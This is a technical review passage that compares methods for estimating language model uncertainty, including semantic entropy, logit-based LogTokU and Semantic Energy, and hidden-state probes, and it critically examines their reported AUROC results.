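In an appendix, Kuhn and colleagues also tested a much simpler score:

$$\text{margin}(x) = p(y^{(1)} \mid x) - p(y^{(2)} \mid x)$$

Here $y^{(1)}$ and $y^{(2)}$ are the two most likely complete answers that beam search finds. This quantity was 0.05 in the Paris example. It differs from the token-level top-two margin, which compares two candidate tokens at one position, and its results can't be carried over to that measure.

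With a 13-billion-parameter model on CoQA, the answer-level margin had an AUROC of 0.54, hardly better than guessing. Kuhn and colleagues suggest two causes. First, subtraction discards the size of the probabilities, so answers at 0.50 and 0.45 have the same margin as answers at 0.06 and 0.01, even though other answers hold 93% of the probability in the second case. Second, the margin ignores meaning. When they read through the model's answers, they found that the margin between two paraphrases was often similar to the margin between two conflicting answers.

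Beam search probably makes the paraphrase problem worse, since the most likely strings are often small variations on one another. When Kuhn and colleagues sampled the two answers randomly instead, the margin did better, but still clearly worse than the other scores.

Two pairs of answers illustrate the problem. In the first, the model's top answer is "Thomas Edison." and the runner-up is "Edison.", with a margin of 0.90 and a semantic entropy of 0.10. In the second, the top answer is "Thomas." and the runner-up is "George.", with a margin of 0.36 and a semantic entropy of 0.87.

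These pairs don't show the failure. A larger margin means more confidence, so the margin correctly ranks the pair that agrees above the pair that conflicts. A margin of 0.90 also leaves "Edison." with a probability of at most 0.05, so the model hardly split its probability between the two phrasings. The Paris example illustrates the failure better because it has a margin of 0.05 between two phrasings of one answer.

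The AUROC of 0.54 is still good evidence against using this margin on questions like those in CoQA, but weaker evidence about why the margin fails. The margin between the two most likely groups, rather than strings, would have shown how much of the failure came from paraphrase, but Kuhn and colleagues don't report it.

### Newer comparisons

Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Semantic Equivalence*, compared scores on eight models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Their prompt asked for a brief but complete sentence, so the models had some freedom in phrasing even when the answer was one name. A judging model decided whether each answer was right. The table gives the average AUROC across the eight models for TriviaQA and for questions from SQuAD.

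| Score | TriviaQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| Sequence probability of one answer | 0.679 | 0.588 |
| Entropy over sampled answers, ungrouped | 0.823 | 0.613 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.860 | 0.676 |

On TriviaQA, semantic entropy scored higher than sequence probability for every model. The gap ranged from 0.061 for Mistral-7B (0.871 against 0.810) to 0.317 for Llama-3-8B (0.874 against 0.557).

Semantic entropy differs from the probability of one answer in two ways, because it samples many answers and then groups them by meaning. The middle row shows the effect of sampling without grouping. On TriviaQA, sampling alone closes about four fifths of the gap between the two measures, and grouping adds only about 0.04. On SQuAD, sampling adds 0.025 and grouping adds 0.063. Sampling may itself help partly by reducing the effect of wording, since an average over several answers depends less on how any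 one of them is phrased. Even so, the full gap on TriviaQA overstates the benefit of grouping by meaning.

Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, also used TriviaQA, but with small models and two formats. In one format the model gave only the answer, and in the other it wrote out its reasoning first. The AUROC results vary a great deal:

| Model | Format | Semantic entropy | Mean token entropy | Sequence probability |
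|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | answer only | 0.699 | 0.694 | 0.676 |
| Qwen3-4B | answer only | 0.753 | 0.825 | 0.847 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | answer only | 0.769 | 0.581 | 0.618 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | answer only | 0.814 | 0.590 | 0.597 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | reasoning first | 0.806 | 0.672 | 0.692 |
| Qwen3-4B | reasoning first | 0.862 | 0.648 | 0.654 |

When the models answered directly, semantic entropy did only slightly better than mean token entropy for Qwen3-1.7B. For Qwen3-4B it did worse by 0.07, and it trailed sequence probability by even more. When the same models wrote out their reasoning, semantic entropy was ahead by 0.13 and 0.21.

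The Qwen results fit the idea that grouping matters more when there is more wording. A direct answer to a trivia question is often just a name, while a chain of reasoning can take many forms. If mean token entropy averages over the reasoning as well as the answer, it would reflect that variety, which could explain its fall from 0.825 to 0.648 for Qwen3-4B. Ou and colleagues instead suggest that methods comparing several outputs benefit from extra information in the reasoning, such as whether different chains agree, which a score from one output can't use.

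Neither explanation accounts for the Llama results. Those models also gave direct answers, yet semantic entropy outperformed mean token entropy by about 0.2. Answer format therefore can't be the only factor, and the model seems to matter at least as much.

Token probabilities might even outperform semantic entropy on short answers. If a model gives an answer a probability of 0.95, ten samples will all agree about 60% of the time. The discrete version of semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be for an answer with a probability of 0.999. Token probabilities separate these two cases without sampling. This might explain the Qwen3-4B result, though Ou and colleagues did not test it.

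Earlier results on short answers support the same conclusion. Gabriel and Wang found that the first content token did as well as agreement among ten samples. Nguyen and colleagues found that sequence probability scored about 0.10 higher than semantic entropy, though they computed semantic entropy from beam-search answers. When Kuhn and colleagues switched from ordinary random sampling to a form of beam search that includes sampling, the AUROC of semantic entropy fell from 0.758 to 0.735. If beam search had a similar effect in Nguyen and colleagues' test, it explains only part of the 0.10 gap.

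The wording objection is strongest against using the raw probability of one full-sentence answer. It is much weaker when the answer is a name or a number, where a score computed from one answer sometimes predicts correctness better than semantic entropy does.

### The cost of sampling

Most of the extra computation for semantic entropy goes into generating the additional answers. More than ten would probably not help much, since Kuhn and colleagues saw no significant improvement beyond ten on CoQA. Grouping ten answers also takes up to 90 runs of the entailment model, because they form 45 pairs and each pair is tested in both directions. The actual number is usually lower, because each new answer needs comparing with only one member of each group. Kuhn and colleagues consider this extra computation small, since the entailment model is much smaller than the model that writes the answers.

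The samples also have to differ enough to reveal uncertainty without becoming nonsense. People usually control this with the temperature, a number that divides the logits before softmax. Values below 1 concentrate probability on the most likely tokens, and values above 1 spread it out. Kuhn and colleagues got the best results at 0.5. At 1.5, many CoQA answers were meaningless combinations of words from the passage, the accuracy of the entailment test fell from over 92% to 61%, and ungrouped entropy did better than semantic entropy.

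### Errors in grouping

Semantic entropy removes the effect of wording only if the entailment model groups paraphrases together. In the Paris example, failing to match "Paris" with "It is Paris" would return the entropy to 1.08 nats. Wrongly merging London with the other two would lower it to 0.

*Semantic Uncertainty Quantification Needs Factual Equivalence* tests this step separately on 1,000 pairs of correct answers in which one answer is much longer than the other, such as "It is Paris." and a full sentence that names Paris as the capital of France. Entailment models gave these pairs an average similarity of only 0.29, although both answers state the same fact. The average was 0.27 when a full sentence was paired with the bare name from the answer key.

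General-purpose sentence encoders, which turn texts into vectors so that a program can compare their topic and content, had the opposite problem. When the researchers changed only the key fact in each correct answer, the original and altered versions still had an average similarity of 0.91.

Those results seem to conflict with the manual checks by Kuhn and colleagues, who found the entailment test about 93% accurate on TriviaQA and 95% on CoQA. But Kuhn and colleagues labelled samples from one model in a fixed format, while the later study deliberately chose pairs that differed in length or form. Grouping is therefore probably reliable when all the answers look alike, and least reliable when phrasing varies most, which is when semantic entropy should be most useful.

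The same researchers trained an encoder to recognise whether two answers to a question state the same fact. Adding it to existing methods improved results in 120 of 126 test settings. The best version had a mean AUROC of 0.76, compared with 0.68 for the strongest existing method. The encoder needs only one pass per answer instead of a comparison for every pair. Its training data came from answers that another model had marked right or wrong, and the matching pairs were always two correct answers. It therefore had no direct training in matching wrong answers that agree, though the researchers report that it groups those as well.

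They also used the encoder to improve scores from a single answer, by giving more weight to the tokens that bear most on the question. The improvement supports the wording objection because this weighting reduces the influence of wording. It also suggests that a score can avoid some of the problem without additional samples.

Even with better paraphrase detection, semantic entropy would still separate answers that are compatible but not equivalent. For example, "in the 1920s" implies "in the early 20th century", but not the reverse, so the two go in separate groups. If each has a probability of 0.5, the entropy is 0.69 nats, although both can be true. Dong and colleagues move the probability of a general answer to the more specific answers that imply it, and raise the uncertainty score if the remaining answers contradict one another. Their method improved AUROC by up to 0.07 over semantic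 entropy on question sets where nested answers are common. On TriviaQA, the average gain was only about 0.01.

### Samples that agree on a wrong answer

Even if answers are grouped perfectly by meaning, the entropy across the groups measures only how much the answers disagree. If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia ten times out of ten, all ten answers fall into one group and the entropy is zero, although the answer is wrong.

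Figures from Kuhn and colleagues suggest how often a model's samples all agree when its answer is wrong. When the 30-billion-parameter model got a TriviaQA question wrong, its ten samples had 3.89 different meanings on average, compared with 1.89 when it was right. On CoQA the averages were 1.77 when it was wrong and 1.27 when it was right. Samples that disagree have at least two meanings between them, so an average of 1.77 means that all ten samples agreed on at least 23% of the questions the model got wrong.

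Some of those answers may have been right, because Kuhn and colleagues used word overlap to label answers, and on CoQA their labels matched human judgement only 89% of the time. Even with perfect labels, though, grouping answers by meaning can remove the uncertainty that comes from phrasing but can't reveal an error that the model makes consistently.

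## The case that softmax discards the strength of evidence

Grouping answers by meaning does not help when a question has several right answers. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked a Llama 2 model to name an American president. The most likely name began with "Barack", but its probability was only 0.377 because the rest was spread over other presidents. A score based on the top probability would flag this answer as uncertain, and so would semantic entropy, since Obama and Lincoln are different answers. Yet almost any name the model was likely to pick would have been right. When they asked about the future of the universe, an open problem in physics, the model gave a single hypothesis with very high probability.

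A low top probability can mean that the model has not learned the answer or that it has learned several good ones. Ma and colleagues (whose paper has also been titled *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Evidence*) argue that softmax hides the difference. They compare a model trained on a question 3 times, with the answers a, b and c, with one trained on it 3,000 times, with the same three answers. Both models produce the same probabilities, but Ma and colleagues expect the second to have higher logits, because each training example raises the logit of the token that came next. Their method, LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty), computes uncertainty directly from the logits.

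### Two kinds of uncertainty

LogTokU borrows a standard distinction. As Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026), in *JUCAL*, define the terms, aleatoric uncertainty is randomness in the data that more examples would not remove, and epistemic uncertainty is a lack of knowledge that more examples would reduce. In LogTokU, aleatoric uncertainty is high when the evidence is divided evenly among the candidate tokens, and epistemic uncertainty is high when there is little evidence in total. This gives four combinations, which Ma and colleagues illustrate mostly with a medical conversation:

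| Aleatoric | Epistemic | Interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | The model does not know | It recommends chromium to diabetes patients |
| low | high | It knows little but has one suggestion | It repeats a product name from earlier in its answer |
| low | low | It is sure | It completes the phrase "has been" |
| high | low | It knows several good continuations | It writes a comma where other words would also fit |

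The president question belongs in the last row and the physics question in the second.

To get numbers, Ma and colleagues take the $T$ highest logits at a position, $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_T$, and their sum $\alpha_0$. They treat these logits as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which is a probability distribution over possible sets of probabilities. Larger parameters concentrate it more tightly, as if it rested on more observations. The two uncertainties are

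$$\text{AU} = -\sum_{k=1}^{T}\frac{\alpha_k}{\alpha_0}\bigl(\psi(\alpha_k+1)-\psi(\alpha_0+1)\bigr), \qquad \text{EU} = \frac{T}{\sum_{k=1}^{T}(\alpha_k+1)}$$

where $\psi$ is the digamma function, which grows roughly like a logarithm. AU is the average entropy of the sets of probabilities that the Dirichlet distribution produces.

Ma and colleagues compare the logit pairs [20, 18] and [30, 28]. Softmax gives both pairs the same probabilities, but with $T = 2$, EU is 2/(21 + 19) = 0.05 for the first pair and 2/(31 + 29) ≈ 0.033 for the second.

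| Logits | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | AU | EU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.679 | 0.050 |
| 30, 28 | 0.88, 0.12 | 0.365 | 0.684 | 0.033 |

The second pair has the same probabilities as the first but a third less epistemic uncertainty. Both values in the AU column are close to the maximum of 0.693, which would mean a tie, even though softmax puts the top token ahead by 88 to 12. They differ because the AU formula uses the logits in proportion (20 to 18 is about 53 to 47), while softmax uses their exponentials. AU therefore also changes when every logit rises by the same amount, so it is not the usual entropy with the strength of evidence separated out.

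Ma and colleagues define a token's reliability as 1/(AU × EU) and an answer's reliability as the average over its least reliable tokens. A token counts as unreliable only when both AU and EU are high. For question answering, they class "knows little but has one suggestion" as reliable. Their rule therefore no longer rejects the president answer, but it still accepts the physics answer, and accepting that answer was half of their complaint about probabilities.

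### Results on TruthfulQA and SemEval

The main test used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions. An answer counted as right if it scored above 0.5 on BLEURT, a trained model that rates how closely a text matches a reference. The table gives the AUROC of each score.

| Model | Probability | Entropy | Semantic entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.614 | 0.643 | 0.492 | 0.718 |
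| Llama 2 13B | 0.684 | 0.725 | 0.537 | 0.798 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.664 | 0.691 | 0.495 | 0.718 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.667 | 0.686 | 0.573 | 0.710 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.648 | 0.665 | 0.540 | 0.736 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.612 | 0.640 | 0.629 | 0.697 |

LogTokU came first for every model, with a mean lead of 0.055 over entropy. That lead shrank in two checks in the appendix. When a small Llama model replaced BLEURT as the judge of the answers, LogTokU's mean AUROC fell from 0.73 to 0.61 and its lead over entropy fell to 0.028. The other check, on Llama 2 13B, varied how many of the least reliable tokens were averaged. With 25 tokens, the best of the seven settings tested and the one behind the 0.798 in the table, LogTokU led entropy by 0.073. With all the tokens in the answer, it led by 0.003 (0.691 against 0.688). Much of the advantage on this model therefore depends on averaging only the least reliable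 tokens, although LogTokU kept its lead at each of the smaller settings.

The other experiment is closer to the president problem. SemEval is a set of tweets that can each express more than one emotion. The model always names its most likely emotion, and an uncertainty score determines whether it also names the second most likely. A correct second emotion earns another point, and a wrong one can take away the point already earned. Ma and colleagues compared this approach with greedy decoding, which always names one emotion, and with "Top-2", which always names two. Top-2 here is a decoding rule, not an uncertainty measure. With Llama 2 13B, greedy decoding scored 74.2%, Top-2 73.7%, an entropy rule 74.9% and LogTokU 86.2%. LogTokU scored highest for all six models, beating the entropy rule by 1.6 to 11.4 percentage points.

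The probability rule was a weak baseline, though, because it named a second emotion only when the first had a high probability. If a tweet expresses both joy and love, the model will probably divide its probability between them, so this rule would withhold the second answer in the very cases where it was likely to be right. The entropy rule named a second emotion when entropy was high. That suits the tweet about joy and love, but entropy is also high when the model can't classify a tweet at all. A fairer baseline would have used the second emotion's own probability.

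### Does training make logits a measure of evidence?

Adding the same constant $c$ to every logit multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^c$, which cancels. The cross-entropy loss depends only on the probability of the correct token, so it doesn't change either. (Ma and colleagues speak of the "scale" of the logits, but multiplying is different from adding. Doubling [20, 18] to [40, 36] would change the probabilities to 0.98 and 0.02.)

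The gradient shows what this means for training. The slope of the loss with respect to each logit is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_v} = p(v) - y_v$$

where $y_v$ is 1 for the correct token and 0 for the others. Both the $p(v)$ and the $y_v$ add up to 1, so the slopes add up to zero. In the earlier example of Australia's capital, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ would raise Canberra's logit by $0.319\eta$ and lower the other three by $0.319\eta$ in total. The loss moves evidence between tokens but adds none overall.

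Ma and colleagues reply with an algebraic identity. Evidential deep learning is a family of methods that train a network to output Dirichlet parameters. Its loss has a classification term and a separate penalty that keeps the evidence small unless the network has good reason for it. They rewrite the cross-entropy loss as an evidential classification term plus a remainder, which they call a "logits constrainer". If $y$ is the correct token,

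$$L = \underbrace{-\ln\frac{z_y+1}{\sum_v (z_v+1)}}_{\text{evidential term}} + \underbrace{\left(L + \ln\frac{z_y+1}{\sum_v (z_v+1)}\right)}_{\text{remainder}}$$

The identity is correct, but it only adds a term and subtracts it again. One could do the same with any other function of the logits. Here are the values for the two pairs, taking the first token as correct:

| Logits | Evidential term | Remainder | Cross-entropy loss |
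|---|---|---|---|
| 20, 18 | 0.644 | −0.517 | 0.127 |
| 30, 28 | 0.660 | −0.533 | 0.127 |

The evidential term rises by 0.016 and the remainder falls by 0.016. Training depends only on their sum, which stays the same, so the remainder does not constrain the common level of the logits. In true evidential learning, nothing cancels the penalty, so it can limit the logits.

The paper's appendix also offers a proof that training always increases the total evidence in the top $T$ logits. If the correct token is among them, one step raises their sum by $\eta$ times the probability outside the top $T$. For Australia's capital and $T = 2$, that is $0.068\eta$, and with all four tokens it is zero. The gain comes entirely from the lower-ranked tokens, so it widens the gap between the top tokens and the rest, and softmax preserves that gap. The gain also disappears as the model learns. Once the answers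 a, b and c each have a probability of one third, further examples of the three cancel out, so the 3,000th exposure adds nothing.

The proof treats the logits as numbers that training adjusts directly, whereas in a real network training adjusts weights that many contexts share, so the logits' common level can move. Wortsman, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Small-scale proxies for large-scale Transformer training instabilities*, found that at high learning rates the output logits of models without weight decay (a rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step) drifted to very negative values towards the end of training. This drift is hard to reconcile with a constraint built into the cross-entropy loss.

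Even training with an evidential loss may not give a reliable measure of what a network doesn't know. From theory and experiments, *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* (2024) concludes that these methods do not represent epistemic uncertainty faithfully. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026) cites a proof that the loss is lowest when the predicted distribution collapses to a single point, but still uses the approach as a practical heuristic, with training stopped early. Meinert, Gawlikowski and Lavin (2022), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Evidential Regression*, also call the version for numerical predictions a heuristic. However, *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?* (2024) reports errors in the proofs of one earlier critique. Ordinary language models provide even less basis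 for measuring epistemic uncertainty, because their training includes no evidential loss.

### What else sets the size of the logits

Taking logarithms in the softmax formula gives

$$z_v = \ln p(v) + \ln Z, \qquad Z = \sum_u e^{z_u}$$

Softmax therefore discards only one number at each position, $\ln Z$. It is 20.13 for the logits [20, 18] and 30.13 for [30, 28]. The claim that logits carry extra evidence depends on whether $\ln Z$ is higher when the model has learned more about the topic.

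Several parts of a model's design affect $\ln Z$ for reasons unrelated to knowledge. Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg (2026), in *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining*, describe the usual ones, which developers add because very large logits cause rounding errors:

- Weight decay holds down the vectors that turn the hidden state into logits.
- Soft-capping, which Google used in its Gemma 2 models, squeezes every logit into a fixed range, by default −30 to 30.
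- The z-loss adds a penalty of $\lambda(\ln Z)^2$ to the training loss, usually with $\lambda = 0.0001$. It would cost [20, 18] 0.041 nats and [30, 28] 0.091.

The z-loss is awkward for LogTokU because it pushes $\ln Z$ towards 0. When $\ln Z = 0$, the logits equal the log-probabilities, so softmax discards nothing. The logits are also all negative, so they can't serve as the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, which must be positive.

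In *Better Embeddings with Coupled Adam* (2025), Stollenwerk and colleagues attribute a shared shift in the output vectors to Adam, the algorithm used to train most language models. Adam rescales the step for each weight separately. Plain gradient descent left a smaller shift than a modified form of Adam. Liang and colleagues note that most models also normalize the hidden state just before computing the logits. This limits how large the logits can get.

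Stollenwerk and colleagues propose subtracting the average output vector from every output vector after each training step. This makes the average logit zero for every prompt but leaves the probabilities, the loss and the gradients unchanged. If the same subtraction were applied to a finished model, the model would write the same text, but its LogTokU scores could rank the answers differently. Suppose the average logit over the vocabulary was 12 for the prompt that gave [20, 18] and 25 for the one that gave [30, 28]. After the subtraction, the pairs are [8, 6] and [5, 3], with EU values of 0.125 and 0.200, so the second answer goes from having the lower epistemic uncertainty to having the higher.

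A useful correlation is still possible, because the average logit depends on the hidden state, which may well differ between familiar and unfamiliar questions. But training doesn't guarantee the correlation, so researchers have to check it for each model. Ma and colleagues themselves exclude models that learned by imitating a larger model's probabilities, arguing that those models' logits no longer carry the strength of evidence.

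### Later tests

Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) reran LogTokU on two models and three question sets in *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation*. Two of these researchers also worked on LogTokU, so this isn't an independent test. BioASQ is a set of biomedical questions, and the numbers are AUROC.

| Model | Questions | Probability | Entropy | LogTokU |
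|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | TruthfulQA | 0.659 | 0.673 | 0.722 |
| Llama 2 70B | BioASQ | 0.571 | 0.597 | 0.590 |
| Llama 2 70B | TriviaQA | 0.601 | 0.593 | 0.644 |
| Qwen3-32B | TruthfulQA | 0.657 | 0.659 | 0.660 |
| Qwen3-32B | BioASQ | 0.639 | 0.647 | 0.645 |
| Qwen3-32B | TriviaQA | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.752 |

LogTokU is ahead in three rows and level with entropy in the other three. Most of these figures have a stated margin of error of 3 to 5 points, so only the lead of 0.086 in the last row looks secure. That row is for TriviaQA, where questions usually have one right answer, so the president argument can't explain the lead.

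Their own method estimates uncertainty for models whose logits are unavailable. They collected about 1,000 answers from the target model and trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to imitate them. They also trained another network to tell the imitations from the originals, which made the small model's imitations closer. To score a new answer from the target, they feed it through the small model and apply the LogTokU formulas to the small model's logits. With GPT-4 as the target, the AUROC was 0.81 on TruthfulQA, 0.70 on BioASQ and 0.69 on TriviaQA.

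Before the imitation training, the small model scored 0.78 on GPT-4's TruthfulQA answers, nearly as well as after it. It also scored 0.78 on Llama 2 70B's answers, higher than the 0.72 that LogTokU got from that model's own logits. If the score mainly measured how much evidence the answering model had gathered, a small model that had not been trained on its answers should not do better than the answering model's own logits. The score may depend more on how plausible the answer is to language models in general.

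*Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) combines logits with semantic entropy. It scores each group of sampled answers by the logits of its tokens instead of the group's probability. The energy of an answer is the average of its negated logits, and the energy of a group is the sum of its answers' energies divided by the total number of samples. Lower energy means more confidence. The method targets questions on which every sample agrees, where semantic entropy is always zero. About 44% of Qwen3-8B's unanimous answers to a set of Chinese factual questions were wrong.

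| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, unanimous answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.716 | 0.761 | 0.667 |
| Qwen3-8B | TriviaQA | 0.696 | 0.748 | 0.621 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | Chinese | 0.774 | 0.802 | 0.589 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B | TriviaQA | 0.751 | 0.810 | 0.658 |

On the unanimous answers, semantic entropy has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, so Semantic Energy finds some errors that semantic entropy can't. But token probabilities also vary among unanimous answers, and semantic entropy was the only baseline Ma, Pan and colleagues used. Repeating the calculation with log-probabilities in place of logits would remove $\ln Z$ and change nothing else. Without that comparison, we can't rule out that the gain comes from information that softmax keeps. Ma, Pan and colleagues also concede that cross-entropy doesn't fix the size of the logits, and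 that logits behave like energies only because of how developers initialize and regularize the network.

In an independent test, *The Role of Ambiguity in Error Prediction via Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) found no gain from Semantic Energy, which had an AUROC of about 0.87 on TriviaQA with Llama-3.1-8B, against 0.88 for semantic entropy. *UT-ACA* (2026) tested the underlying idea with detectors trained to label each token of a Llama model's output as certain or uncertain. A detector that used the total amount of evidence had a mean accuracy of 58%, while one that used only the share of the evidence pointing to "uncertain", a normalized quantity like a probability, reached 71%. Normalizing the evidence did not make the signal worse here, but the result doesn't carry over directly to raw logits because these detectors learned their evidence from labelled examples.

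## The case for reading hidden states instead

The logits that softmax turns into probabilities come from the hidden state, and some researchers look for signs of error there. A model has a hidden state after every layer, because each layer reads the current vector and adds an update to it. The usual tool is a probe, a small classifier that estimates from a hidden state whether something is wrong. Most probes are logistic regressions. For a hidden state $h$, the estimate is

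$$\hat{y} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot h + b)}}$$

where researchers fit the weights $w$ and the constant $b$ on labelled examples, such as answers already marked right or wrong.

### What each step can discard

Liang and colleagues distinguish four points where one can observe a model's uncertainty. The table lists them in the order they arise.

| Observation point | What one reads there | What the next step discards |
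|---|---|---|
| Updates | The vectors that the parts of each layer add | Which part added what |
| Hidden state | The sum of those updates | The vector's overall size and the common level of the logits |
| Token probabilities | The next-token distribution | The wording |
| Meanings | The probabilities of groups of answers | – |

Each row determines the one below it. Anyone who has the last hidden state can compute the token probabilities, and so any score based on them. If $C$ records whether the answer is right and $p$ is the token distribution, then

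$$I(C; p) \le I(C; h)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another.

Most models rescale the hidden state to a standard size before computing the logits. The states (3, 4) and (6, 8) point in the same direction, so they produce the same probabilities. If answers were usually right when the state was (3, 4) and wrong when it was (6, 8), a probe could separate the two cases, but no score based on the probabilities could.

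The inequality doesn't give the size of the loss, which may be small at the last layer. A vocabulary has far more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so the complete list of probabilities generally preserves the rescaled state. Much more information is lost when a score reduces that list to one number, such as the entropy.

Liang and colleagues also warn that information can be present without being usable. Under greedy decoding, the prompt determines every hidden state, so by the same argument the prompt contains at least as much information about correctness as the hidden states do. But extracting it could require redoing the model's computation and knowing the correct answer. Whether hidden states predict correctness better than token probabilities therefore has to be tested.

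### How much the hidden state adds

Liang and colleagues tested this with three models and 3,000 questions from each of three datasets. They trained classifiers to predict whether the greedy answer was right, starting with features of the meanings of 20 sampled answers. They then added ten features of the token probabilities, including mean token entropy and the top-two margin. After that, they added a compressed hidden state from layer 17, and finally features of attention and of each layer's updates. The table gives the AUROC for two of the models.

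| Features | Qwen2.5 TriviaQA | Qwen2.5 PopQA | Qwen2.5 MMLU | Llama-3.1 TriviaQA | Llama-3.1 PopQA | Llama-3.1 MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings | 0.871 | 0.922 | 0.796 | 0.882 | 0.893 | 0.768 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.929 | 0.803 | 0.894 | 0.899 | 0.773 |
| + hidden state | 0.908 | 0.965 | 0.807 | 0.899 | 0.907 | 0.774 |
| + updates | 0.910 | 0.960 | 0.807 | 0.900 | 0.913 | 0.775 |

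Across all nine combinations of model and dataset, adding the hidden state raised the AUROC by 0.009 on average. Only two gains exceeded 0.01, both for the instruction-tuned Qwen model on open questions. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test, the hidden state added almost nothing.

Each row of features includes the rows above it, so these figures measure what the hidden state adds to the output, not how well it would do alone. This makes the comparison fairer than the usual one between a trained probe and a single untrained score. Liang and colleagues found that ordinary scores such as mean token entropy did no better than a trained classifier at the same observation point, and mostly did worse. Some of the advantage other studies credit to hidden states may therefore come from training on labels.

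The study also tested whether directions of the hidden state that barely affect the logits contain information about correctness. A probe that used only those directions predicted correctness well. But adding them to the rest of the hidden state improved the prediction very little, so the other directions already contained most of that information.

### Detecting a planted error

The gap between probes and output scores can be much larger when the target is something other than the correctness of the answer. Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026), in *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, gave models arithmetic problems with several steps and planted a wrong result in an earlier step. They trained a probe to distinguish contexts with a planted error from clean ones, and compared it with six signals computed from the token probabilities:

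- the highest token entropy in the output
- the mean token entropy
- the mean token entropy over the first 20 tokens
- the lowest top-token probability
- the mean top-two margin
- the mean surprisal of the chosen tokens

They then checked whether the same probe could predict which planted errors would spoil the final answer, meaning that the answer was right without the error but wrong with it. All figures are AUROC.

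| Model | Probe, planted error | Best output signal, planted error | Probe, spoiled answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.985 | 0.574 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.993 | 0.622 | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.994 | 0.587 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.990 | 0.637 | 0.47 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 0.989 | 0.694 | 0.50 |

The probe detected planted errors almost perfectly but was no better than guessing at predicting spoiled answers. Every case in the second test contained a planted error, and in the intervention experiments the probe flagged 96–100% of such cases. A probe that flags nearly every case can't rank them by outcome. A probe trained on spoiled answers might do better, so the result doesn't show that the hidden states lack this information. The models solved at most 31% of the clean problems, and only those could count as spoiled, so the last column is based on few cases.

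The output signals also missed the planted errors, which is less surprising. Suppose an earlier step contains the error 3 × 4 = 13 and the next step is to add 5. A model that uses the 13 should give "18" a high probability, since 18 is the correct continuation of the text. The token probabilities then correctly indicate low uncertainty about the next token, even though the answer is wrong.

For spoiled answers, the mean top-two margin had an AUROC of 0.585 on the smaller Llama model and 0.621 on the larger one, both further from chance than the probe's.

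The direction of this result is unclear. Goel and colleagues say they reversed the margin so that a smaller one counts as a sign of error. But the AUROC of mean surprisal was 0.417 and 0.411 on the same two models, so spoiled answers tended to have lower surprisal, and lower surprisal normally goes with larger margins. The published margin figures may therefore be unreversed. If so, the Llama models were more confident in the spoiled answers, and trusting answers with large margins would have been a mistake.

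The near-perfect detection also calls for caution. A probe that averaged the vectors of all the prompt's tokens already had an AUROC of about 0.91 before the first layer, where each vector depends only on its own token. The digits and units alone must therefore reveal many of the planted errors. They probably don't account for all of the detection, since a probe trained on four types of error detected the fifth with an AUROC of at least 0.916. Even so, detecting a wrong number in the text is a different task from predicting whether the model's own answer will be wrong.

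### Features for confidence and correctness

Probes find a useful direction in the hidden state without explaining what it represents. In *Are LLM Uncertainty and Correctness Encoded by the Same Features?*, Patel, Chen and colleagues (2026) tried to separate confidence from correctness inside Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B using sparse autoencoders. These networks rewrite a hidden state as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, so that each active feature is more likely to match one recognisable concept.

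They gave the models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and measured the entropy over the four answer letters. The quarter of questions with the lowest entropy counted as confident and the quarter with the highest as uncertain. The middle half was left out. This gave a two-by-two split:

| | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | A | B |
| Uncertain | C | D |

A feature counted as an uncertainty feature if it was more active in C than in A, because the answers in both groups were right and only the confidence differed. It counted as an incorrectness feature if it was more active in B than in A, and as a mixed feature if it passed both tests. By these tests, Llama had 700 features for uncertainty alone, 255 for incorrectness alone and 102 mixed features.

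They then set features to zero and let the model continue. Removing a single uncertainty feature could reduce Llama's accuracy by up to 10 percentage points. Removing incorrectness features one at a time usually changed nothing. Removing 55 selected mixed features together raised accuracy from 61.9% to 63.0% and cut mean entropy from 0.824 to 0.205 nats. The model became much more confident but only slightly more accurate, which shows that an intervention can change confidence and accuracy almost independently.

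The evidence for the incorrectness features is the weakest part of the study. Patel and colleagues tested thousands of features without correcting for the number of tests, so some would have passed by chance. Removing those features would also have no effect. When they split the questions at the median entropy instead, only 7.5% of Llama's incorrectness features stayed in the incorrectness category, though most of the others moved to the mixed category.

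Three mixed features from layer 18, in the middle of the network, predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.787. That is impressive for so few features, but the entropy over the answer letters did slightly better in this test, reaching 0.805 without any training.

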